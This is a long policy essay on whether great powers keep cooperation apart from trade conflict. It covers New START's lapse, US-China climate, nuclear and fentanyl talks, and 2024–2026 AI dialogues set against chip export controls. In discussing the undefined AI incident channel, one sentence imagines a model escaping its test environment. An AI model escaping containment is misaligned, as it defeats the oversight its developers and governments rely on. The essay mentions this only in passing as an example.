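The essay gives two reasons why the Cold War is a bad precedent. First, the superpowers urgently needed nuclear rules in 1962 because hardly any existed, whereas by 2023 they had them. Second, the Cold War ended in Soviet defeat, after which NATO moved east and several arms treaties collapsed. The first reason depended on New START's limits lasting. The essay predicted that they would guide military planning through 2026 and probably beyond, but the treaty has since expired.

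The second reason rests on mistaking sequence for cause. The Soviet economy was in trouble before Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, and the treaty removed missiles that Moscow particularly feared. It is harder to dismiss the worry that once a government settles the issues its rival cares about, it will have little left to bargain with on other issues. In the earlier example, A and B could reach a deal only by negotiating their two issues together. But the United States was never likely to trade NATO's future for a warhead limit that Russia also needed.

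The United States had a fairly good record on New START, even though it left other agreements. It withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating, and from the Iran deal while Iran was complying. Under New START, it cut its deployed warheads by 380 and accepted years of inspections. Russia disputed whether the United States had properly converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers so that they no longer counted. The Americans said they had, and by 2023 the two sides had worked out extra procedures for checking the tubes.

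Russia's distrust of Washington is also a poor reason to prefer a larger deal. Russia could watch American silos and submarines by satellite and respond to a violation by adding warheads of its own. Enforcing an American promise never to enlarge NATO would have been much harder. With an unreliable partner, small agreements whose violations can be detected and answered are safer than a single bargain about all of European security.

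The essay adds that "time is on our side", because the United States could not build up its forces quickly. That assumption matters more than the four premises, since linkage works only if the other side wants a deal more. Bugos cites a Federation of American Scientists estimate that both countries could roughly double their deployed strategic forces by loading spare warheads onto existing missiles and bombers. The United States would then have more deployable strategic warheads than Russia. Russia was also spending heavily to replace the tanks and shells it was losing in Ukraine, so it too had reasons to want a limit.

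### American doubts about the treaty

Some Americans agreed with the Russian essay that arms control could not be separated from politics, but thought the United States was the side losing out. Dodge (2023), in *On Arms Control and Why New START's Suspension Does Not Really Matter*, borrows the strategist Colin Gray's paradox that arms control agreements achieve little between enemies, because they are hostile, and are unnecessary between friends. She objects that New START forced cuts on the United States while leaving Russia free to add some weapons, and that it ignored Russia's short-range nuclear arms and several new systems. She argues that offering to keep talking whatever Russia did wasted attention and invited contempt, and that Washington should instead prepare to load more warheads onto its missiles.

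Dodge also points out that inspectors could sample only 2–3% of Russian forces a year, but a small random sample can deter large-scale cheating. Suppose inspectors check ten missiles a year, chosen at random, and Russia has secretly overloaded one missile in ten. The inspectors have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year, and an 88% chance over two years. If Russia has overloaded only one in a hundred, the first-year chance falls to about 10%, but the military benefit of cheating is also smaller.

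The calculation doesn't help when there are no inspections. Schneider (2022), in *Trust Without Verification*, criticized official confidence in the treaty for this reason, after the State Department certified Russia as compliant two years into the pause in inspections. McCaul (2023), the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked in a joint letter whether Russia had used technical compliance as a pretence to violate the treaty's spirit.

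Gray's paradox does not fit New START's first decade very well. Relations became openly hostile in 2014, but the two governments kept inspecting each other's missiles for another six years. Dodge is more persuasive about the treaty's coverage, since a limit can't restrain weapons it doesn't cover. Her argument also matters politically because the Senate would have to approve any successor. Three leading Democratic senators, all supporters of arms control, warned in February 2023 that Russia's compliance would be critical to how the Senate judged a future treaty.

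### Expiry and the Shenzhen declaration

In September 2025 Putin offered to respect New START's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Russia was still fighting in Ukraine and under sanctions, but he did not ask the United States to stop weapons deliveries or lift sanctions in return. Russia had gone back to compartmentalizing, at least on this point. Relations with Washington had improved since Trump's return, which may have made the offer easier, and Russia also stood to benefit from keeping American forces capped.

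Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The limits lasted three years after Russia suspended the treaty, and lapsed because Washington did not want to be bound by a treaty that left out China. China has long refused three-way talks on reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

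On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, the same day Trump and Xi discussed AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) has four points. The first three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel, and the immunity of state officials from international courts. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

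The declaration contains no limits on weapons, no inspections and no date for the dialogue. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, writes in Arms Control Today that the same three countries, with Britain and France, said more about disarmament in January 2022. He adds that the five have held talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results. He proposes that all five freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. As of early December 2026, no such negotiations had begun.

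Putin said that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The declaration did not mention Ukraine or the sanctions that still kept most Russian businesses from trading with the West.

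## US–China climate and nuclear talks during the trade war, 2014–2025

The United States and the Soviet Union had little trade left for the Cold War embargo to disrupt, but the United States and China traded about $590 billion of goods in 2014. When the two governments began a trade war in 2018, each could do the other far more economic harm than the Cold War superpowers could have. Between 2014 and 2025 they also negotiated over climate change, illegal drugs and nuclear weapons, and talks on each subject broke down at least once.

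Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. In the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), the United States said it would cut its emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. China said its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030, when non-fossil sources would supply about 20% of its energy. Each government chose its own target, and neither asked for a concession on another subject.

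The announcement also mattered to other countries. The 2015 Paris Agreement could take effect only when at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had joined. The United States and China together produced almost 40% (Barnes, Dai and Luh, 2020, *How the US and China Could Renew Cooperation on Climate Change*).

### Climate cooperation under Trump's first tariffs

President Donald Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. His first broad tariffs on Chinese goods took effect thirteen months later. By then, most high-level climate cooperation had stopped.

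Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University has compiled more than 400 clean-energy agreements that China signed with other governments over three decades. In U.S.-China Nexus' *Diverse Approaches to Clean Energy Cooperation With China* (2023), she says that the United States signed a record number under Obama and no new ones under Trump. The Trump administration also closed the two governments' climate working group and ended a ten-year energy cooperation framework that dated from 2008.

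Technical work lasted longer. Early in Trump's first term, officials still held an energy efficiency forum in Denver, and a joint Clean Energy Research Center ran workshops, according to Dialogue Earth's *What's next for US-China climate cooperation*. The center formally continued throughout that term, but by late 2020 Barnes and colleagues found no sign of new studies.

The tariffs may have contributed to this decline. Barnes and colleagues say the trade war further strained the relationship, and that the administration also made joint academic research harder. CSIS's *Don't Blink* reports that most of the 90 or more channels between the two governments went dormant during Trump's first term. But the administration wanted neither climate agreements nor many regular meetings with Chinese officials, so it would probably have let most of these channels lapse even without a trade war.

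California pursued its own climate agreements with China. Days after Trump announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, the state agreed to work with China's science ministry on carbon capture and other clean technologies, and to set up a climate institute with Tsinghua University (Stanway, 2017, *Why China and California are trying to work on climate change*). In April 2022 it signed a memorandum with China's environment ministry (Good Authority, *California, not Biden, is leading climate cooperation with China*). California could share regulations and research with China during a trade war, but it had no power to set a national emissions target or lower tariffs.

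### The oasis and the desert

In January 2021 John Kerry, President Joe Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "critical standalone issue" and said the United States and China needed to "compartmentalize", according to Terra Daily's *US will work with China on climate despite other differences*. He also promised that Washington would never drop its complaints about intellectual property, market access or the South China Sea in exchange for progress on climate.

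China rejected this the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said that cooperation in particular areas could not bloom the way flowers in a greenhouse do in winter. In March, reporters asked whether Kerry could keep climate apart from competition over supply chains and cybersecurity. He conceded that "perhaps not all of it" could be separated, according to S&P Global.

When Kerry went to Tianjin for talks in September 2021, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that the Americans wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said relations had worsened because Washington had wrongly decided that China was a threat and was trying to contain it. He said Washington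 had caused the problem and so had to act first, and that cooperation had to benefit both sides and not be "one-way traffic".

The last point is the strongest part of the Chinese argument. Kerry proposed to protect climate talks, where Washington most wanted China's help, while leaving in place the sanctions and technology restrictions that China wanted removed. To Beijing, this looked more like an American choice of agenda than a neutral rule. Wang referred Kerry to two lists of complaints and three "bottom lines" that Chinese officials had given the State Department in July. These included demands on visas, sanctions, tariffs and technology controls, and demands that the US respect China's political system and its claim to Taiwan.

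Nixon had used similar reasoning about Moscow in 1969, and the usual objection to it also applies here. China is itself vulnerable to floods and heat, so cutting its emissions would not be a favour to Washington. Kerry told reporters that climate was "not a geostrategic weapon", according to *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*.

But China could want lower emissions and still want something in return for a joint success that Biden badly needed. The Lowy Institute says that Chinese policymakers were reluctant to give Washington easy political wins without concessions on other issues. Kerry could not offer any, which Shi, in *Climate crisis*, attributes to both Kerry's limited authority and Biden's refusal to trade other issues for climate progress.

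China did not apply its argument strictly. Three weeks after the Tianjin talks, Xi announced that China would build no new coal power projects abroad. On 10 November, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the two governments issued a joint declaration, although American tariffs and technology restrictions were still in force.

Relations had improved a little by then. In September the United States had dropped its request for Canada to extradite Meng Wanzhou, a Huawei executive whose release China had demanded in one of its lists, and Biden and Xi were about to hold a video summit. The declaration was also easy to sign. In the *U.S.-China Joint Glasgow Declaration on Enhancing Climate Action in the 2020s* (2021), the two countries agreed to share methods of measuring methane, and China promised a national plan to reduce it. But China did not join the pledge by more than 100 countries to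 cut methane by 30%. The two governments also planned a climate working group, which had not started work when Beijing suspended the talks nine months later.

### Eight channels

Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. Beijing considers the island part of China and objects to official American contact with it. On 5 August it cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation in five other areas, according to the Foreign Ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022).

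| Channel | Returned | After |
|---|---|---|
| Talks between theatre commanders | September 2024 | Biden–Xi summit at Woodside, California, November 2023 |
| Defence policy talks | January 2024 | Woodside |
| Talks on military safety at sea | April 2024 | Woodside |
| Repatriation of illegal migrants | By mid-2024 | Woodside and American complaints about migration |
| Legal assistance in criminal cases | Unclear | |
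| Action against transnational crime | Unclear | |
| Counternarcotics | November 2023 | Woodside |
| Climate talks | November 2022 | Biden–Xi meeting in Bali |

*The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Shattuck, 2026) gives the dates of the defence policy talks and the commanders' call. China resumed taking back migrants without announcing it, according to VOA's *China resumes cooperating with US on illegal migration*. By late 2024 the Institute for China-America Studies counted more than 20 active dialogues. One was on law enforcement and may have covered some of the work listed as unclear.

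Shattuck argues that Beijing chose to cancel these talks because it thought Washington would miss them more than China would. Biden wanted action on climate and on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that was killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. Beijing was punishing his administration for a trip by the Speaker that he had no power to forbid, and any prominent member of Congress could provoke the next suspension.

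Climate talks resumed first, perhaps because both governments had to attend the annual UN conference anyway. They made little progress at first. In February 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon crossed the United States, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. When Blinken went in June, Wang demanded an end to "illegal" economic sanctions, the suppression of Chinese technology and interference over Taiwan, according to Pacific Forum (2023). Washington did not meet those demands, but Kerry was in Beijing for climate talks a month later.

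Kerry and his Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, completed their next agreement at the Sunnylands estate in California in early November. The *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023) finally put the Glasgow working group into operation. They agreed that each country's 2035 target would cover the whole economy and every greenhouse gas, and that each would aim for at least five large carbon-capture projects by 2030. They also revived the energy efficiency forum, which had lapsed after the Denver meeting.

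The statement appeared on 14 November, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. At the meeting, they restored the military and counternarcotics channels and agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023).

### One round of nuclear talks

American and Chinese officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023 for their first nuclear arms control talks in five years. There was no second round, and on 17 July 2024 Beijing said it would hold off on further talks because Washington kept selling weapons to Taiwan.

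Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the packages that Washington had approved since the first round:

- $300 million of military electronics and support in December 2023
- $75 million more in February 2024
- $300 million of parts for F-16 fighters on 5 June
- $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle before striking a target, on 18 June

The last two arms sales to Taiwan make the explanation plausible, since Washington approved them only weeks before Beijing's announcement. But the United States had been selling arms to Taiwan for decades. In August 2023 Biden offered for the first time to finance a transfer with American military aid, and China still attended the talks that November.

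Beijing may also have had little interest in continuing the talks, and the arms sales may have given it a respectable reason to stop. American officials had already complained that it was declining a second round and had not replied in substance to their proposals. China was building up an arsenal much smaller than the American one, and talks could have brought pressure to reveal its plans or limit the build-up.

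There is little sign that China suspended the nuclear talks because of chip controls. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024* (2024) records a question about American plans to tighten the controls. Lin accused Washington of trying to suppress China's semiconductor industry, but he did not connect this to the nuclear talks, whose suspension he announced at the same briefing. He said China was still willing to communicate about arms control if Washington respected its "core interests", of which he named only Taiwan.

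### A tariff with a condition

In the fentanyl dispute, by contrast, Washington used trade to demand cooperation, as it had in 2018. In Buenos Aires that December, Xi promised Trump that China would control all varieties of fentanyl, and Trump postponed a tariff increase. China imposed the controls on 1 May 2019. Nine days later, with the trade talks failing, Trump raised the tariffs anyway, but China kept the drug controls in place.

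In February 2025 Trump put an extra 10% tariff on all Chinese goods, saying that China was not doing enough to stop shipments of chemicals used to make fentanyl. He doubled it in March. China responded with tariffs and warned that his measure would damage cooperation against drugs. On 30 October Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed that Trump would halve the fentanyl tariff and China would restrict shipments of the chemicals to North America.

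This was tactical linkage, and it produced a bargain because each side could do what the other asked. China could license chemical exports without giving up anything important, and Trump could lower a tariff he had imposed by executive order. The tariff may not have achieved more than ordinary cooperation would have. In September 2024, under the arrangement made at Woodside, China had already placed controls on three fentanyl ingredients without pressure from a tariff.

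### Was it trade or Taiwan?

China's breaks with Washington in 2022 and 2024 both followed American actions over Taiwan. It did not break off climate or nuclear talks over the largest trade measures of the period, and some channels reopened soon after them:

- **October 2022.** Washington imposed sweeping controls on chips for China. Five weeks later, in Bali, Biden and Xi agreed to resume climate talks.
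- **October 2023.** Washington tightened the chip controls. Within a month, the two sides held nuclear talks and issued the Sunnylands statement.
- **May 2024.** Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, batteries and solar cells. The climate working group met again in Beijing that September.
- **April 2025.** American tariffs on most Chinese goods climbed to 145%. Military officers still held working talks in Shanghai that month, according to CSIS.

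The most likely explanation is that China could answer trade measures in kind. It met tariffs with tariffs, and export controls with limits on rare earths and other minerals. It had no equivalent response to a Speaker's visit, so it held military exercises and withdrew cooperation that Washington wanted.

Economic measures did block some military contacts. In September 2018 Washington sanctioned the Chinese army's procurement department and its head, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian weapons. Beijing recalled its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponed military talks. By 2023 Li was defence minister, and China refused to let him meet the American defence secretary in Singapore while the sanctions on him remained. These sanctions, though, targeted the military itself and an official Washington later wanted to meet.

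Trade conflict may also have made Beijing more willing to react strongly over Taiwan. In 1997, when trade relations were much better, China responded mildly to a visit by an earlier Speaker, Newt Gingrich. But China was also much weaker then, so the comparison cannot show how much the trade conflict mattered.

Trump's opposition to climate agreements, not trade or Taiwan, caused the longest interruptions in climate cooperation. He ended most of it in 2017, and on his first day back in office in January 2025 he ordered a second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Kerry had tried to keep climate separate from other disputes with China, but that could not preserve cooperation under an American president who opposed the policy itself.

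### Solar panels, batteries and cars

Climate cooperation overlapped with the trade conflict because countries cut emissions with products, such as solar cells, that both governments wanted their own companies to make. In 2012 the United States imposed duties on Chinese solar cells after a complaint by the manufacturer SolarWorld, and by 2014 China had imposed duties on American polysilicon, the material used to make them. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies that included SolarWorld. China responded by suspending a working group on cyber security, but it continued to negotiate on climate.

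Six months later Obama and Xi still treated clean technology as something to develop and trade together. They promised to encourage trade in "green goods" and renewed joint research on clean vehicles. According to the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation*, the plans also included an American trade mission to China and a 380-megawatt solar plant there under a commercial agreement between American and Chinese companies.

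Chinese manufacturers then pulled far ahead. *US-China Trade Tensions and Clean Energy Investment in Third Countries* (Sutton, Qiu and Williams, 2025) describes clean-energy supply chains as somewhat diversified in 2015. China now makes most of the world's supply of many parts and finished goods for solar and wind power, batteries and electric cars. In 2022 Congress passed large subsidies for American production. In May 2024 Biden raised the tariffs on Chinese electric cars from 25% to 100%, on solar cells from 25% to 50%, and on batteries for electric cars from 7.5% to 25%.

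These tariffs are substantively linked to climate policy because they make clean energy more expensive. If solar cells make up a tenth of the cost of a solar farm, a 50% tariff on them makes the farm 5% more expensive, and developers will build fewer farms. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) warns that escalating tariffs could slow the move to clean energy. It also argues that some trade measures are necessary because China could use its control of supply chains to coerce other countries. It adds that voters will support the transition for longer if more countries share the benefits.

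The negotiators mostly left this overlap out of their talks. At Glasgow they discussed solar power and storage only in terms of connecting them to the grid. The Sunnylands statement does not mention solar panels, batteries, electric cars or tariffs. Kerry and Xie supported tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 without addressing who would make the equipment. They were much more specific about methane, nitrous oxide, refrigerants, forests and carbon capture, where American and Chinese companies competed less. Lewis similarly finds little government cooperation on electric cars and batteries, and attributes this to worries about competition.

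These omissions made it easier to reach agreements, which were still useful. Methane warms the atmosphere far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide, and a country can repair leaking gas pipes regardless of who makes its solar panels. But the agreements did nothing to lower the price of the technologies that would replace most coal and oil.

For most of this period the trade restrictions also left both countries able to use clean technology. Washington kept Chinese products out to protect American manufacturers and avoid dependence, while China was eager to sell. That began to change in December 2023, when Beijing started requiring export licences for graphite, the main material in battery anodes. In 2025 it restricted exports of several other critical minerals and of technology for making battery cathodes. These controls allowed it to withhold some of what other countries needed to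 build their own clean-energy industries.

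## AI talks and chip controls between the United States and China, 2024–2026

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the same day President Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, solar cells and batteries. Over the next two and a half years, the two governments reached several modest understandings on AI, fought and then paused a tariff war, and argued about chips throughout.

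### The mismatch in Geneva

Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold the Geneva talks. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems. The Chinese delegation, led by Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, used the meeting to protest American export controls.

The chip controls began on 7 October 2022, when Washington restricted sales to China of advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The American experts could not bargain over chip licences, and Chinese diplomats who specialized in relations with Washington probably had little to offer on testing models. The two governments held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office.

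The Geneva talks were a poor test of compartmentalization, since only one side was trying to practise it. China raised the chip controls as a grievance, much as Khrushchev had raised the steel pipe embargo with Harriman in 1963, but it did not publicly make loosening them a condition of talking.

Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. Sixteen days later the United States tightened its chip controls again and extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need. The new rules included the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. It did not withdraw the nuclear statement, which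 it could keep without giving anything up.

### The two records by date

| Date | AI talks | Trade and technology measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 – October 2023 | | Washington imposes chip controls, then tightens them |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Biden raises tariffs the same day |
| November–December 2024 | Statement on nuclear use | Tighter chip controls; Chinese ban on three minerals |
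| 2025 | No announced round | Tariff war and rare-earth limits, then a truce |
| January 2026 | | Washington opens the way to H200 sales |
| May 2026 | Beijing: leaders agree on a dialogue | Sanctions before the summit, chip guidance after it |
| September 2026 | Washington: incident channel | Truce extended to 10 January 2027 |
| October 2026 | | US civilian agencies told to stop using Chinese AI |
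| November 2026 | Shenzhen: "minimum guardrails" | Rule on remote use of American chips |

### Chips for rare earths

The tariff war of 2025 made AI talks difficult, and the new Trump administration did not seem to want them. By April the steepest tariffs and China's rare-earth licensing were in place. The two sides lowered the tariffs after trade talks in Geneva in May. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025) presents the outcome as a success for American pressure.

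During this dispute, Washington began to bargain with its export controls. In April it had blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It reversed the decision in July, and Bessent said the ban had been a "negotiating chip" in the trade talks. On 29 September Washington extended its blacklist to any company at least half owned by listed firms, which affected thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths.

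Trump and Xi suspended both measures after meeting in Busan on 30 October. The notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and the wider truce was to last about as long. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says China committed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths, but China suspended the October controls for a year and kept the April licensing system. American imports of the restricted materials stayed far below their previous level.

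This was tactical linkage between two trade measures, and it worked quickly. It also weakened the American claim that export controls are purely a matter of security, because Washington had suspended one of those controls to get magnets.

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. The following month, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of this class. Washington asked for nothing on AI safety in return. Few sales followed. AsiaOne reported that after Shenzhen, Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" as Chinese companies tried to build their own chips.

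### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, despite friction in the weeks around the summit. According to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026), Washington had sanctioned Chinese refineries for buying Iranian oil and three companies for supplying satellite images to Iran. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an "industrial scale".

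Two weeks after the summit, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they needed licences to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies, even those outside China. On 4 June, China's Commerce Ministry urged Washington to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026), but the two governments continued to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington.

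On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Bessent proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Greer said that controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were not up for discussion, although Beijing had wanted to reopen them more consistently than any other issue, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

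China had accepted the channel by the end of that week without getting the chip controls reopened. It did get tariff cuts and an extension of the trade truce, which Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists alongside the AI dialogue and the incident channel. Beijing may have accepted the AI items on their merits, or as part of a package it liked overall.

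Neither government had ambitious goals for the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

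In October the U.S. government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. China's Commerce Ministry objected on October 20, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Three weeks later, Bessent set out his plan to exchange testing practices in a speech in New York.

### What exists on paper

| Understanding | Who has confirmed it | What has happened |
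|---|---|---|
| Humans decide on nuclear use | Both governments, in writing | Nobody outside can check |
| AI dialogue | Both governments, in writing | Talks in Manhattan and Shenzhen |
| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing | Agreed, but "incident" is undefined |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent | A plan |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Mainly the American side | No published terms |
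| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent | No published procedure |

The two accounts of the Washington summit match except in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the Chinese list refers throughout to "AI". A spoken understanding about military operations is not very secure if the governments report even the name differently.

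Both governments expected another exchange in the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen counted as it. Berkowitz points out that the governments had not explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each would have to tell the other. A model escaping its test environment might qualify, as might a cyberattack by a criminal using a Chinese model, but these would call for very different messages.

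The Shenzhen results are less clear. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails but does not specify them. In RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026), Trump says that he and Xi agreed to work out joint safety measures, which suggests that the measures did not yet exist.

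In China's account, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should increase their contacts, prevent AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. This is compatible with Bessent's claim about military decisions, but it is much more general and states Xi's position rather than an agreement. The account also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", so its editors were willing to report agreements. In the remarks AsiaOne reports, Bessent cited no written text for the understanding on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

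Trade officials had made more progress. They held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video on 13 November, Ng reports, and its agriculture working group was due to meet soon. But the tariff cuts still awaited a final decision.

### The rule that took effect during the summit

Washington filed its rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the main provisions in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

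A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. About 760 H200s would reach it. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between them. The rule also applies if the operator takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips.

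Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also deletes most of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a Biden-era system that the Trump administration had never enforced. That system would have controlled exports of some models' *weights*, the numbers that a trained model consists of. On balance the new rule is much stricter for China, but Washington also used it to remove regulations it was not enforcing.

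The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A Council on Foreign Relations fellow said he had never seen such a thing (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

Bessent heads the Treasury, so he oversaw the writing of the new chip restriction while also negotiating with China about AI safety. A division of work between agencies therefore cannot explain why the talks and the controls stayed separate.

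China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry both responded on 17 November. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington insisted on it. Neither ministry's published remarks mentioned the AI dialogue. Two days later, Xi welcomed Trump and discussed AI with him.

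### Did the talks or the measures affect each other?

There is little sign that chip controls stopped AI talks. Washington tightened or restated its controls within three weeks of the Lima, Beijing and Shenzhen meetings, and China did not publicly withdraw from any AI understanding in response. When China retaliated in 2024, it restricted mineral exports. The most likely exception is that no second round of talks followed Geneva, but the American election and the two sides' different agendas could explain that equally well.

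There is little evidence that AI talks loosened the controls. The H200 decision came five months before the Beijing summit, and Greer kept chips out of the September talks. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary had delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. If so, the administration was probably protecting the truce and its supply of rare earths more than the AI dialogue, which had barely begun.

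Trade measures, however, clearly affected each other. Rare-earth controls helped get the ownership rule suspended, and both governments said so publicly. This makes the lack of similar evidence for AI more informative, because these governments do not usually hide their bargains when they think they have won something.

### Separation, thaw or thin talks

The record fits *real separation* fairly well, the reading in which both governments have decided that AI risks deserve attention whatever happens over chips. Greer explicitly separated the issues by excluding chip controls, and China accepted the incident channel anyway. But the two governments discussed AI inside their trade negotiations, as Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows. The same four officials handled tariffs, minerals and AI incidents. If He Lifeng walked out over tariffs, the meeting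 on AI would end too, even if nobody meant to disrupt the AI talks.

Another possibility is a *thaw*, in which AI talks and trade improve together because both leaders want better relations. The timing in 2025 and 2026 supports this. The governments announced no AI round during the tariff war, began a dialogue after the truce, and reached each new AI understanding at a summit that also dealt with trade. Geneva and Lima are evidence against it, since Biden's government was raising tariffs and tightening controls in the same months. The considerable friction in 2026, including the remote-access rule, also counts against it. The gap in AI talks in 2025 may simply reflect a new president's lack of interest.

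The talks may also have survived because they demand so little. No AI understanding so far limits models, allows inspections or requires either government to reveal secrets, so leaving would not relieve China of any burden. That does not guarantee the talks will survive, however. In 2022 Beijing cancelled talks that it thought Washington would miss, and both sides would lose little by cancelling a dialogue this limited. Bessent has called the military understanding one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, which gives Beijing a little more reason to think that Washington would mind losing it.

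The simplest explanation for the record so far is that the AI talks have had little substance. Concluding that the two governments have really separated the talks from the trade conflict would require evidence that they would protect a commitment involving significant concessions, and they have not yet made one.

### What Miami and January could show

Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the truce. They are less likely to agree on AI rules, since the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI. If they extend the truce and schedule another AI session, all three readings will remain possible.

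A lapse on 10 January would be more informative:

- If the two governments suspend the AI dialogue soon after tariffs rise, that would favour the thaw.
- If officials keep meeting and start exchanging testing methods during a new tariff war, that would favour real separation.
- If the dialogue and the channel continue to exist but nobody uses them, that would favour thin talks.

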